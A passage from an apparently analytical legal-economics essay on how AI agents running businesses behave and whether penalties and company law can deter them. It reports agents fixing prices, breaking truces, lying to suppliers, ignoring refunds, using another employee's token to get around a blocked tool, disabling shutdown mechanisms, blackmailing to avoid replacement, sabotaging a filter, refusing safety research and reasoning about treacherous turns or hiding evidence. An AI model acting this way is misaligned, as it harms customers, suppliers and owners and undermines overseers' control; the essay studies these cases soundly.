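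Fable 5 was even more prone to collude. Across five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes further simulations in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collude would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

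Some agents readily broke the agreements they made. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, so Sol could expect most of the sales while giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin. TechRepublic counts 11 truces that Opus 5 broke across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

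Customers also fared badly. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and did not send it. In its written reasoning, it went back and forth over whether to pay, at one point leaning against it because answering more emails would take more than $3.50 worth of its time. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, and it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

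The models often lied to suppliers. Fable 5 and Opus 5 invented cheaper quotes from competing distributors, and Opus 4.6 lied about exclusivity. An early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, kept a duplicate shipment that it knew the supplier had failed to bill for.

The attempts to make rivals dependent come closest to the pursuit of control. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer to influence its prices. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the early Mythos Preview, that model went further by supplying a competitor and then threatening to cut off the supply in order to dictate prices. But controlling a rival's prices is also a way to earn more money, so an agent interested only in money might have done the same.

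Profit did not always require the misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, roughly 1.5 percent of its final balance, and it still won. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its Arena and came last. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but much of the shortfall came from gullibility. In one run it sent a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced membership. These agents seem to have pursued money and at least sometimes misjudged how to get it.

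### A real business for a day

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial with actual customers. Bottleneck Labs gave Saul, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a working iPhone app for 24 hours. Saul had $250 in a checking account, $100 on a virtual card, an email address, full control of a computer and unlimited tokens. Its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

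Saul began sensibly, checking the accounts and improving the code. It then spent much of the day looking for somewhere to advertise, but bot-detection software kept blocking it. Saul asked the founder of a patient support group if it could promote the app on the group's forum. He said yes, and when the forum's security check blocked Saul, he agreed to post the message himself.

As the deadline approached, Saul tried to raise the user count by arranging a $99.50 campaign in which 50 paid testers would install the app. The campaign gave the testers an incentive to buy the product, so the business would in effect have been paying its own customers. Saul also sent many emails to people who had tested the app. In the last 12 hours, it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

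The business went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs reported a $447 loss in its headline, but the listed balances fell by only $99.50, the price of the tester campaign.

Paying for the testers had been surprisingly difficult. One card would not work and Saul could not log in to the other properly, so it tried a bank transfer. It found the bank behind the checking account but had no login details. Saul was trying to pay an invoice, but a human employee who looked for ways into the company's bank account late at night would look like a thief.

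This case differs from most of the vending misconduct because the owner was the victim. Saul spent the owner's money to raise a number that looked like growth but was worth very little. Baumol's sales-maximizing manager also sacrificed profit for higher sales but could expect a higher salary in return, while Saul had nothing comparable to gain.

### Who ended up with the money

None of these reports describes an agent that moved money to its own account. Saul wasted the owner's money. Most of the misconduct in the vending simulations enriched the agent's own firm at the expense of customers, suppliers and rivals, or would have if it had worked.

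The simulations were a poor test for embezzlement, however. A vending agent has no private account, and any dollar it gives away lowers its score. Saul and Luna had access to real bank accounts, which makes their cases more informative, but Saul had only a day and both agents worked for owners who were watching closely. Andon Labs has monitored real vending machines for some time, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists power-seeking, deception and scamming customers among the behaviors the company looks for. Andon Labs would probably have publicized an agent that paid itself, because it is a safety company.

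Unlike insiders who tunnel, the vending agents tried to move value from outsiders into the firm, which would have left the investors better off unless somebody sued. In the United States, customers who win a price-fixing case can recover three times their loss, so an owner whose agent overcharged customers by $20,000 could owe them $60,000. The closer human precedent is a sales manager who joins a cartel to meet a target, although the agents had no bonus to gain.

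It also supports the suspicion that La Porta and colleagues' formula would give poor forecasts for today's agents, because no trial has shown an agent that wanted diverted money for itself.

### Agents that faced replacement

The best-known evidence that AI models try to stay in operation comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. The model read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In a version where the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs.

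Anthropic then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. Some models blackmailed people when they faced only replacement, and some acted harmfully when they faced only a conflict over goals. When the researchers removed both, no model blackmailed anyone. This is better evidence about aims than the vending tests because it isolates possible motives. But the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options and put the compromising email in plain view, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

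In a simpler test, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models easy problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. They may have been trying to finish the task rather than to preserve themselves.

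Newer Claude models look better in the published tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, reports about 2,900 simulated investigations in which other AI models tried to provoke bad conduct. Scores for unprompted self-preservation were very low, as for the two previous models. The investigations covered many situations rather than simply repeating the blackmail scenario, so they cannot show exactly how much has changed since 2025.

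Records of ordinary work suggest the same thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes occasional attempts by the model, during use inside the company, to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1.

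In one test, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the company had blocked the usual tool for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token, noted that using it was ethically questionable, and submitted the change under that employee's name. An owner would be right to object, but there is no sign that the agent was pursuing anything except finishing the task.

### Work the agent objects to

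An agent can also harm its owner by secretly doing worse work than it could. In one test for Opus 4.6's system card, Anthropic asked several models to write a filter for internal use, in a scenario meant to make them dislike the filter's purpose. Opus 4.1 sabotaged the filter in 0.8 percent of cases, once by setting the threshold so high that the filter would look sound but produce no meaningful results. Opus 4.6 and two other newer models never sabotaged it.

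The owner of such an agent might never find out. If the bookshop agent were biased against a publisher, it could write dull descriptions of that publisher's books, and the owner would probably conclude that the books were hard to sell.

Opus 4.1 gained no money from the sabotage and did not become harder to replace. If it acted out of dislike for the task, its motive was neither consumption nor control. But the evidence is thin, and Anthropic calls the scenario somewhat leading and contrived. The scenario also implied that each alarm from the filter would cost the company money, so the model might have been trying to prevent that expense.

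Refusal appears to be more common than sabotage. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 7.2 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 18.1 percent. In one case, Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research meant to stop models from noticing that they were being tested. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity suggested that it genuinely regarded the work as harmful.

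In rare cases, Mythos 5 has also tried to email a company's board or the financial regulator when it suspected fraud. Here too it was acting on its own objection, although it is usually honest about this when users ask.

### How far to trust the trials

Critics of the vending tests point out that Andon Labs practically asked for ruthless behavior. In Vending-Bench 2, it told agents that only their final bank balance would count and that they should do what it takes to maximize profits. Anthropic called this wording unusually direct and warned developers to be careful with it. In the Arena, Andon Labs also told agents that all but the most profitable would be shut down.

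The threat of shutdown makes the Arena almost useless for telling agents' aims apart, because an agent must beat its rivals whether it wants profit or survival. If Fable 5 had formed its cartels to avoid being shut down, the emails might have looked the same.

The instructions do not explain everything, though, because agents with the same instructions behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds that Opus 5 did not. Nobody told any of the agents to lie to suppliers. Owners of real businesses also give blunt instructions, as Bottleneck Labs did, so an agent that takes them too literally is a realistic problem. The vending tests cannot show how the same agents would behave if the owner had asked for a decent profit and honest dealing.

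A harder problem is that the agents often realize they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Cheating customers it believes are imaginary may reveal little about what the model is pursuing. But the same model refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs pushed it to, so it still followed some rules in the simulation. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm.

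Suspecting a test can make an agent behave better or worse. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Fable 5, however, used its awareness of being tested to excuse its behavior. An assessor who learns that an agent recognized a test therefore does not know which way to correct the result.

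Better-designed tests may not solve this. The UK AI Security Institute showed pairs of records to Mythos 5, each containing one record from real use and one artificial copy. The model identified the real one 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also notes that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, although the effect on its behavior seemed modest.

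An agent's written reasoning gives some evidence of what it is pursuing, but that reasoning can change within a single run. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then later proposed it to a rival on the grounds that it could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later suggested price floors. Each model may have pursued the same aim throughout and changed only its justification, or it may have had no consistent aim.

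The Institute's other tests make the second possibility more plausible. On its own, Mythos 5 never undermined the safety research that the Institute gave it. The Institute then gave models a record that made it look as if they had already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 percent for three earlier models. Its apparent goal therefore depended partly on the actions the record attributed to it.

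Conduct also changes between versions, even those released within a few months of one another. Andon Labs found lying and bullying in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, neither in Opus 4.8 apart from price-fixing and the threats that went with it, and some of both again in Fable 5. Models can also behave well for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to collude and wrote about ethics and integrity, while Opus 4.8, when it declined, seemed worried about being caught.

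Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date in the company's own behavioral tests, but within a week Andon Labs' results showed it breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic tested a wide range of situations, while Andon Labs tested only how the model runs a shop. An owner who wants an agent to run a shop should give more weight to Andon Labs' results.

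### What an assessor can conclude

The evidence fits literal pursuit of the assigned target better than any other single aim. This aim explains Saul's testers, the borrowed access token and most of the vending misconduct. If an assessor knows only that a current agent misbehaved while running a business, their first guess should be that it was pursuing the numerical target its owner set.

The evidence for the other aims is weaker. Some models in 2025 acted to avoid replacement, and Opus 4.1 occasionally sabotaged a task that it was meant to dislike. No trial here shows an agent enlarging its organization for the sake of size or acquiring computing power for itself. Saul had unlimited tokens and so no reason to acquire more, and Opus 5's preference for saving tokens would suit almost any aim.

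Not having seen an agent divert money is little reassurance when the trials are so few. An agent that would divert money in one run out of five would still have a 7 percent chance of producing 12 clean runs in a row, and about a 25 percent chance of producing six. Even a low rate of misbehavior can add up over many outputs. An agent that produced 1,000 outputs a day and misbehaved in 0.01 percent of them would do so about once every ten days.

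An assessor can learn more by changing one thing at a time, as Anthropic did in the blackmail experiment. For the bookshop agent, the assessor could present the same sale offer twice, once with a promise that the agent will move to another shop and once with notice that it will be shut down. If the agent recommends the sale only when promised the move, it probably values staying in operation. A second pair of trials could keep the offer and change the target from the December balance to the owner's total return, to see whether the late payments to suppliers stop.

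The result would apply to one version of a model with particular instructions and tools. If the owner changes the model, or gives the agent access to a bank account it lacked during the trials, the assessor has to repeat them. Even then, an agent that recognizes the trial may recommend the sale because it expects somebody to be checking.

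## Testing penalties and pay

Much of the law's deterrent effect on human insiders depends on things they personally want to keep. An executive who is tempted to divert money risks prison, a fine, a ruined career and a fall in the value of their own shares. Each of these incentives affects an AI agent only if the agent wants or avoids something comparable.

### What each incentive relies on

| Incentive | What it uses in a human insider | Nearest counterpart in an AI agent |
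|---|---|---|
| Prison | Fear of losing freedom, family life and years of earnings | Shutdown, if this would interfere with the agent's aim |
| Fines | Desire to keep personal wealth | A fine on the firm, if the agent's aim depends on the firm's money |
| Ban from office | Desire for future salary and status | Loss of permissions, although a copy could take over the job |
| Clawback of pay (making an executive return a bonus) | Reluctance to give up money already received | Loss of a budget for the agent's own use, if it has one |
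| Loss of reputation | Desire for future jobs and other people's respect | Lost business for the firm or for the model's developer |
| Share-based pay | Desire for wealth, tied to the firm's value | An instruction to increase the firm's value |

An AI agent can't be imprisoned, so the closest equivalent is switching it off. Some models acted to avoid replacement in the 2025 tests. But an agent that has already met its target, or expects a successor to meet it, loses nothing by being replaced. Switching off such an agent still ends its misconduct, but the threat of being switched off doesn't deter it.

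To ban an AI agent from office, a regulator would have to decide what to ban. If it banned Luna from managing shops, Andon Labs could start the same model under another name, with the same instructions and memory. Every other business that used the underlying model would lose its agent too if the regulator banned the model itself.

Owners can't claw back pay from Luna or Steve, because nobody pays them. An owner could instead give an agent a monthly computing budget to spend as it liked, and cut the budget after misconduct. But no trial so far has shown an agent acquiring computing power for itself, so an agent might not value the budget, and cutting it might not deter misconduct.

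Reputation works a little better, because an agent that wants the firm to earn money has a reason to keep customers. That reason disappears if the agent will run the firm only briefly, as Saul did. A model's reputation also matters to its developer, which can lose sales when the model behaves badly in public.

Share-based pay makes a human insider bear part of any loss. An AI agent doesn't need this incentive, since the owner can tell it to raise the value of the firm. But the agent may then pursue the measure of value rather than the value itself, as Saul did when it tried to pay for users. Executives also manipulate share prices, but they usually have other things to lose if they are caught.

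Developers reward and penalize models during training, which looks more like pay than anything an owner can offer. However, training changes what the model tends to do, whereas a bonus offers an executive a bargain without changing what the executive wants. Training can also teach a narrower lesson than the developer intended. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), compares the model to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors, and which may learn only to avoid the living room.

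### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose a violation, such as overcharging customers, is worth 50 to whoever runs the firm. The authorities have a 0.2 chance of detecting it, and the firm holds assets of 100. A fine that took all the assets would cost 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, which is less than 50, so a fine alone would not deter the violation.

Now suppose a human manager also faces prison and would pay 300 to avoid it. The expected loss rises to 0.2 × (100 + 300) = 80, which is enough to deter the manager. For an AI agent, the value it puts on continued control, *V*, takes the place of prison. The threat of a fine and removal deters it only if

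0.2 × (100 + *V*) > 50

which means that *V* must be more than 150.

| Decision-maker | Loss if caught, besides the firm's 100 | Expected loss | Does the violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fears only the fine | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Human who fears prison | 300 | 80 | No |
| AI agent that values control at 100 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| AI agent that values control at 200 | 200 | 60 | No |

These calculations count the firm's 100 as a loss to the decision-maker. An agent that cared about control but not about the firm's money would have to value control at more than 250.

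It is also unsafe to rely on the agent's attachment to control. The agent that values control at 200 obeys the law when the chance of detection is 0.2. If it could reduce that chance to 0.15 by muddling the records, its expected loss would fall to 45, which is less than it would gain from the violation. An agent that doesn't value control would ignore the threat of removal, but it would also have less reason to hide the evidence.

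Raising the fine doesn't solve the problem. At a detection rate of 0.2, the fine would have to exceed 250 to outweigh a gain of 50. A legislature could set it at 1,000, but a firm that has 100 could still lose only 100.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) formally analyzes how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, so they may take up activities that do more harm than good, and may also take too little care. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may be wrong to build the plant, and may also spend too little on making it safe.

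One remedy is to require firms to hold more assets. In the example, a firm with more than 250 would have enough to lose. But this rule also excludes people who would do more good than harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines this trade-off. Andon Market opened with $100,000. A $1 million requirement would have kept it from opening, although a gift shop is unlikely to cause that much damage.

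Shavell shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. People whose assets almost cover the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so admitting them adds very little risk. A requirement equal to the harm would exclude them and lose some useful activity for almost no benefit.

The law can also let poorer firms operate if they buy insurance. Suppose a firm has $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm expects to pay only $1,000 because it cannot pay more than it has. If it must buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the firm has more reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

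Insurance can improve care as well, provided the insurer can observe it. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured firm an expected $100, but would take $500 off its premium if it were insured. If the insurer cannot observe care, insurance reduces it, because the firm pays the same premium however careless it is and the insurer covers much of the damage. Shavell finds that a plain asset requirement may then work better.

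An insurer could probably check whether an AI agent needs a second signature for large payments. Checking what goals the agent is pursuing would be much harder. Insurers could therefore offer lower premiums to owners who install spending limits, but would be less able to do so for owners who choose a well-behaved agent.

Both remedies affect the agent only if it cares about the firm's future assets. A fine in March has no effect on the bookshop agent's December target, whether the shop holds $10,000 or $10 million. The owner would care about the fine, so the capital requirement would influence the owner's choice of target more than the agent's conduct.

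### The dispute over punishment

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies run by algorithms would be "impossible to punish". He means companies with no human controller, where an algorithm makes every decision and the person who set it up can no longer change it. A government can threaten to imprison a human controller, and the controller's friends and relatives can apply pressure, but an algorithmic entity that planned an attack would risk only the resources it spent on the plan.

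Such an entity also might not try to survive. LoPucki gives the example of a system designed to maximize widget production, which might do best to commission a factory and then destroy itself. Threatening to shut the system down would achieve nothing once it had ordered the factory.

However, LoPucki states the claim more carefully as being that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". This is a large concession, because most business law concerns means. Competition authorities, for example, let a shop pursue profit as long as it doesn't fix prices.

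Arbel and colleagues argue in their "resource constraint thesis" that any agent with goals needs resources to achieve them, including money, licenses and above all computing power, without which the agent cannot run. A court that confiscates these resources makes the goals harder to reach. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to obey the law, even if it feels no fear and attaches no value to obedience.

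According to the thesis, instrumental convergence provides leverage over an agent, because an agent that wants more vending machines to help with its goal also has a reason not to lose the ones it has.

The vending trials weakly support the thesis, since a clear penalty might have changed Opus 5's decision to ignore refund requests. But the thesis works best for agents with long-term goals, and it is of little use against the system that needs only one factory or the bookshop agent on December 30.

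Another difficulty is that the owners bear the loss, because the firm's assets ultimately belong to them. If an agent has wasted their money on unnecessary shops, a court that confiscates what remains would only make them poorer. The thesis is much more useful when the agent has harmed outsiders, such as customers or competitors, than when it has harmed the owners.

Penalties are also harder to apply to an AI agent that can copy itself. LoPucki points out that if identical entities exist in three countries, a court that seizes the assets of one leaves the other two untouched. Human owners cannot copy themselves, and a judge who finds the same person behind three companies has grounds to treat the companies as one.

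Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy without money or computing power is like DNA in a test tube. The original agent has to give it resources and can then no longer use them itself. They also expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers against whom they can enforce a contract.

This works well against an agent that merely hides a copy of itself, but not against one that divides its assets. If the firm in the earlier example split its 100 among four companies and committed the violation through one of them, it would risk only 25, and its expected loss would fall from 20 to 5. Arbel and colleagues think the costs of registering and funding each company would discourage this. Registration alone probably wouldn't, since LoPucki found that forming a company can cost as little as $70. A minimum capital requirement for each company would do more, because dividing 100 among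 four companies would leave each below the minimum.

Arbel and colleagues are therefore more convincing than LoPucki about ordinary violations by a long-running agent whose target is the firm's money. Current agents often have such targets because their owners assign them. But LoPucki was describing entities that have no human owner and may have been set up to do harm, and confiscation is much less likely to restrain them.

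### Knowing which agent to punish

A penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and the rest deny responsibility.

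Investigators would want to know which human was behind the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means knowing which AI agent acted, where an agent is a lasting unit with a reasonably coherent set of goals. Such an agent might be one copy, all seventeen copies or a group that includes several different models.

The article uses twins, Anna and Betty, to show why this matters. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and a court would have to punish both. The law therefore has to treat everyone who shares a goal as one unit, which is hard with software that can divide and recombine.

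The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. The human owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.

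The certificate supplies thin identity, because a victim could trace it to an entry in a public registry and from there to the A-corp's human owners. Browsers already verify websites' identities with similar technology. Getting everyone to participate is harder, since a dishonest agent could present false credentials and some of its customers might prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law would eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public.

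Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone having to identify the agents' goals. The A-corp would be responsible for anything done with its certificate, even if one of its agents had exceeded its authority. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals might lose everything, so it would share control only with agents it trusted and restrict the rest. For example, if a manager were told to book a flight to Istanbul and one of its agents preferred Copenhagen, the manager might let that agent research taxis but not buy the tickets.

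Some managers would make mistakes, and Arbel and colleagues expect some A-corps to waste money and fail. The survivors would be those run by programs with compatible goals. Courts could then treat each surviving A-corp as a single agent that responds to penalties.

This is a prediction about entities that do not yet exist. The selection argument also has a weakness, because competition eliminates firms that lose money, whether or not they obey the law. In the earlier example, a firm that fears only the fine gains 50 from the violation and loses 20 on average, for an average net gain of 30. If nothing else changed, firms that broke the law would tend to outgrow those that obeyed it.

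Owners have a different reason for concern. The A-corp would come to act consistently on the goals of the AI that holds the master key, and the owners might not share those goals. The key would let that AI spend the firm's assets and settle its lawsuits, which would make it easier for courts to hold the firm responsible but would also give the AI most of the powers of a human insider.

### Feelings and patience

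Arbel and colleagues make claims only about how AI agents behave, in response to the objection that penalties work on humans because humans feel fear and disappointment. An agent that changes its plans when a tool stops working could also change them when a plan becomes more expensive, whatever it feels. Arbel and colleagues also note that even *E. coli* bacteria swim toward nutrients and away from toxins. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties.

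This reply refutes the claim that deterrence requires feelings. But the bacteria respond to a toxin that is already in the water, whereas a legal penalty may come two years after the violation, or never. To be deterred, an agent must keep roughly the same goals for that long and take a distant risk seriously. The trials give reason to doubt both, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 each noted the legal problem with fixing prices but later chose to do it.

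A more troubling objection is that an agent might behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong enough to succeed, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp might make this easier by giving the agent money and legal standing.

Arbel and colleagues reply that agents would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would lead them to do so where courts can see and confiscate what they acquire. A lawful way to get rich would also make rebellion less attractive. Suppose an agent expects 100 from obeying the law, 500 from a successful rebellion and nothing from a failed one. It would rebel once its chance of success passed 20 percent. If the A-corp doubled the value of obeying the law to 200, the agent would wait until the chance passed 40 percent.

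That would be a real improvement, but an agent that kept growing stronger might still reach 40 percent, and the wealth it built up through the A-corp could help it get there. The threat of confiscation would not deter the agent by then, because it would rebel only when it expected to be able to resist.

The agent might not get the lawful reward either. If its private goals differed from the owner's, the owner could take all the profits as dividends and close the firm. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and suggest that owners might find it worthwhile to pay a successful AI a "salary" by letting it use some assets for its own goals. Owners would then be paying for good behavior they now expect for free, and they would need to know what the agent wanted in order to pay it.

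The article also argues that other A-corps would have an interest in defending a legal order from which they profit, and that the methods they develop to monitor their own agents could help humans monitor the A-corps. The first argument depends on the other A-corps having different goals from the rebel, which might not be the case if thousands of them ran on the same model. LoPucki observes that copies of an algorithm can predict one another's actions and may cooperate without an agreement.

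The reply to this objection is much weaker than the reply about feelings. It gives reasons an agent might wait longer before turning on people, and reasons others might resist it, but little reason to think penalties would still restrain an agent strong enough to ignore the courts.

### Making humans pay

If penalties have an uncertain effect on the agent, the law can direct them at people. Humans own the firm, choose the agent and write its instructions, and they fear losing money. Under the A-corp proposal, owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could still go after owners' personal assets if the owners had given the firm too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used the firm to conceal fraud. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing would also be liable.

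Liability should influence owners who can foresee a problem. An owner who may have to compensate overcharged customers has a reason to forbid price-fixing, limit the agent's budget and read its emails. Liability has less influence on owners who are abroad, hard to find or themselves judgment-proof.

Even a wealthy and conscientious owner may be unable to prevent an AI agent from causing harm. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. It may be right to hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager encouraged the killings or ignored warnings, but often only the employee knew about them beforehand. AI agents make many decisions that nobody reviews, and an owner who reviewed them all would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

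The article concludes from this that holding a human liable for harm that was impracticable to prevent "supplies no deterrence". That goes too far, because the owner could still have decided not to use the agent. Suppose an agent brings its owner a benefit of 30 but has a 4 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 in a way that nobody could foresee. The expected harm is 40, which exceeds the benefit, so it would be better if the owner did not use the agent.

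Under strict liability, where people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, a wealthy owner would expect to pay 40 and would not use the agent. Under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they took too little care, the owner would expect to pay nothing and would use it. Limited liability has much the same effect, because if the agent ran an A-corp with assets of 100, the expected payment would be only 4.

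Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when some precaution is available. Suppose the owner of that A-corp could cut the risk from 4 to 2 percent by spending 3 on monitoring. Under strict liability, monitoring would reduce the expected payment by only 2, so the owner wouldn't bother. Under negligence, it would remove the whole expected payment of 4, so the owner would monitor. Shavell's analysis shows that this is why people with few assets sometimes take proper care under negligence but not under strict liability.

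Some people may use an AI agent to avoid responsibility. LoPucki describes a founder who tells an algorithm to maximize financial returns and lets it choose the methods. If it chooses a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended one, although they might bring a lesser charge of recklessness. Legal scholars call cases where nobody is held responsible for the harm the "accountability gap". A German rule might narrow this gap. It requires shareholders to compensate the company for the resulting damage if they deliberately or through gross negligence let someone legally barred from being a director run it. A court would first have to accept that the rule covers software.

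Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more doubtful that liability can influence the AI itself. They argue that the law keeps human agents loyal through their self-interest. A broker who cheats a client may lose income, reputation and perhaps freedom, while an AI agent has none of these. Its behavior depends on its training, safety rules and instructions, and making it legally liable would not in itself change any of them. An earlier version of the argument, *Agents Aren't Agents*, lists as a common misconception the belief that agency law makes AI agents loyal.

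Cheong and colleagues are right about the law as it stands, since Luna owns nothing that a court could take. But an agent does not need its own wealth to respond to a penalty. If it is instructed to increase the firm's profit, a fine on the firm works against that goal. The A-corp is also an attempt to create the assets that Cheong and colleagues say are missing. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether agents have lasting goals that losing those assets would hinder, and there is still little evidence that they do.

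The companies behind the agent are also hard to pursue. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build the agent, before the owner adds instructions. Cheong and colleagues note that when the agent causes harm, an outsider often cannot tell whether one of these companies tested it too little, knowingly took a risk or accepted one danger to avoid a worse one.

Employers in many countries are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Some scholars want to apply the same principle to AI providers, but Cheong and colleagues think it fits badly. American courts decide whether an act belonged to the job partly by asking whether the employee was serving a personal purpose. They may treat drunkenness as part of a sailor's working life but not a truck driver's. AI agents don't drink, get tired or run private errands, so these tests give little guidance.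 The A-corp proposal avoids the question by treating every act that carries the certificate as the firm's own.

Cheong and colleagues would rather make it easier for victims to win. Strict liability for certain kinds of harm would remove the need to prove fault. Courts could also require a company that holds the relevant evidence to show it was not responsible. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defective products with presumptions that help victims who lack information.

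When an agent loses its owner's money, it is usually more useful to hold the developer liable than the owner. The owner has already suffered the loss, so making the owner liable would add nothing, whereas the developer can correct the model for all its customers. But the owner has normally signed a contract, and *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and send disputes to private arbitration. If an agent wasted $50,000 on a second bookshop and the contract capped claims at a year's fees of $6,000, the owner would recover at most $6,000, even after proving that the model was at fault.

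## Testing rules on self-dealing and transactions

Besides penalizing insiders after a loss, company law tries to stop their bad deals in advance or reverse them afterwards. Most of these rules apply only when someone with power over the firm stands to gain personally from the deal, and an AI agent may gain nothing that the law recognizes.

### How the law polices insiders' deals

A strict reading of the duty of loyalty would rule out all business between a company and its insiders. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) note that no country finds such a ban practical, perhaps because many of these deals make commercial sense. Countries instead use some mix of disclosure, approval by people with no stake in the deal, lawsuits and criminal penalties.

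The economists compared the rules by sending lawyers around the world the same invented case. Mr. James owns 60 percent of Buyer, a listed company, and 90 percent of Seller, which has closed some of its shops and no longer needs all its trucks. James proposes that Buyer purchase the spare trucks for cash equal to a tenth of Buyer's assets. If Buyer overpays by $100, James loses $60 through his stake in Buyer and gains $90 through his stake in Seller. The lawyers explained what the law in 2003 required James to do to complete the deal, and how Buyer's other shareholders could have fought it.

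In Britain, James had to disclose his interest, an independent adviser had to review the terms, and the other shareholders then voted without him. Once they approved the deal, it was hard to challenge in court. In Italy, the directors with no interest in the deal approved it, although they owed their seats to James. Shareholders with 5 percent of the company could sue, but they generally could not undo the purchase. To win damages, they had to prove the directors had been negligent.

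Delaware relied more on judges. James could take part in the board's decision, but if a shareholder sued, the board had to prove the deal's "entire fairness". That test covers the price and how the board handled the deal, including who proposed it, how the two sides negotiated and what the directors knew.

Delaware has since moved closer to the British approach. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025) protects most deals with a controlling shareholder from damages and court orders if a properly informed committee with at least two disinterested directors approves them in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders has the same effect. Previously, either kind of approval only shifted the burden of proof to the shareholder who sued.

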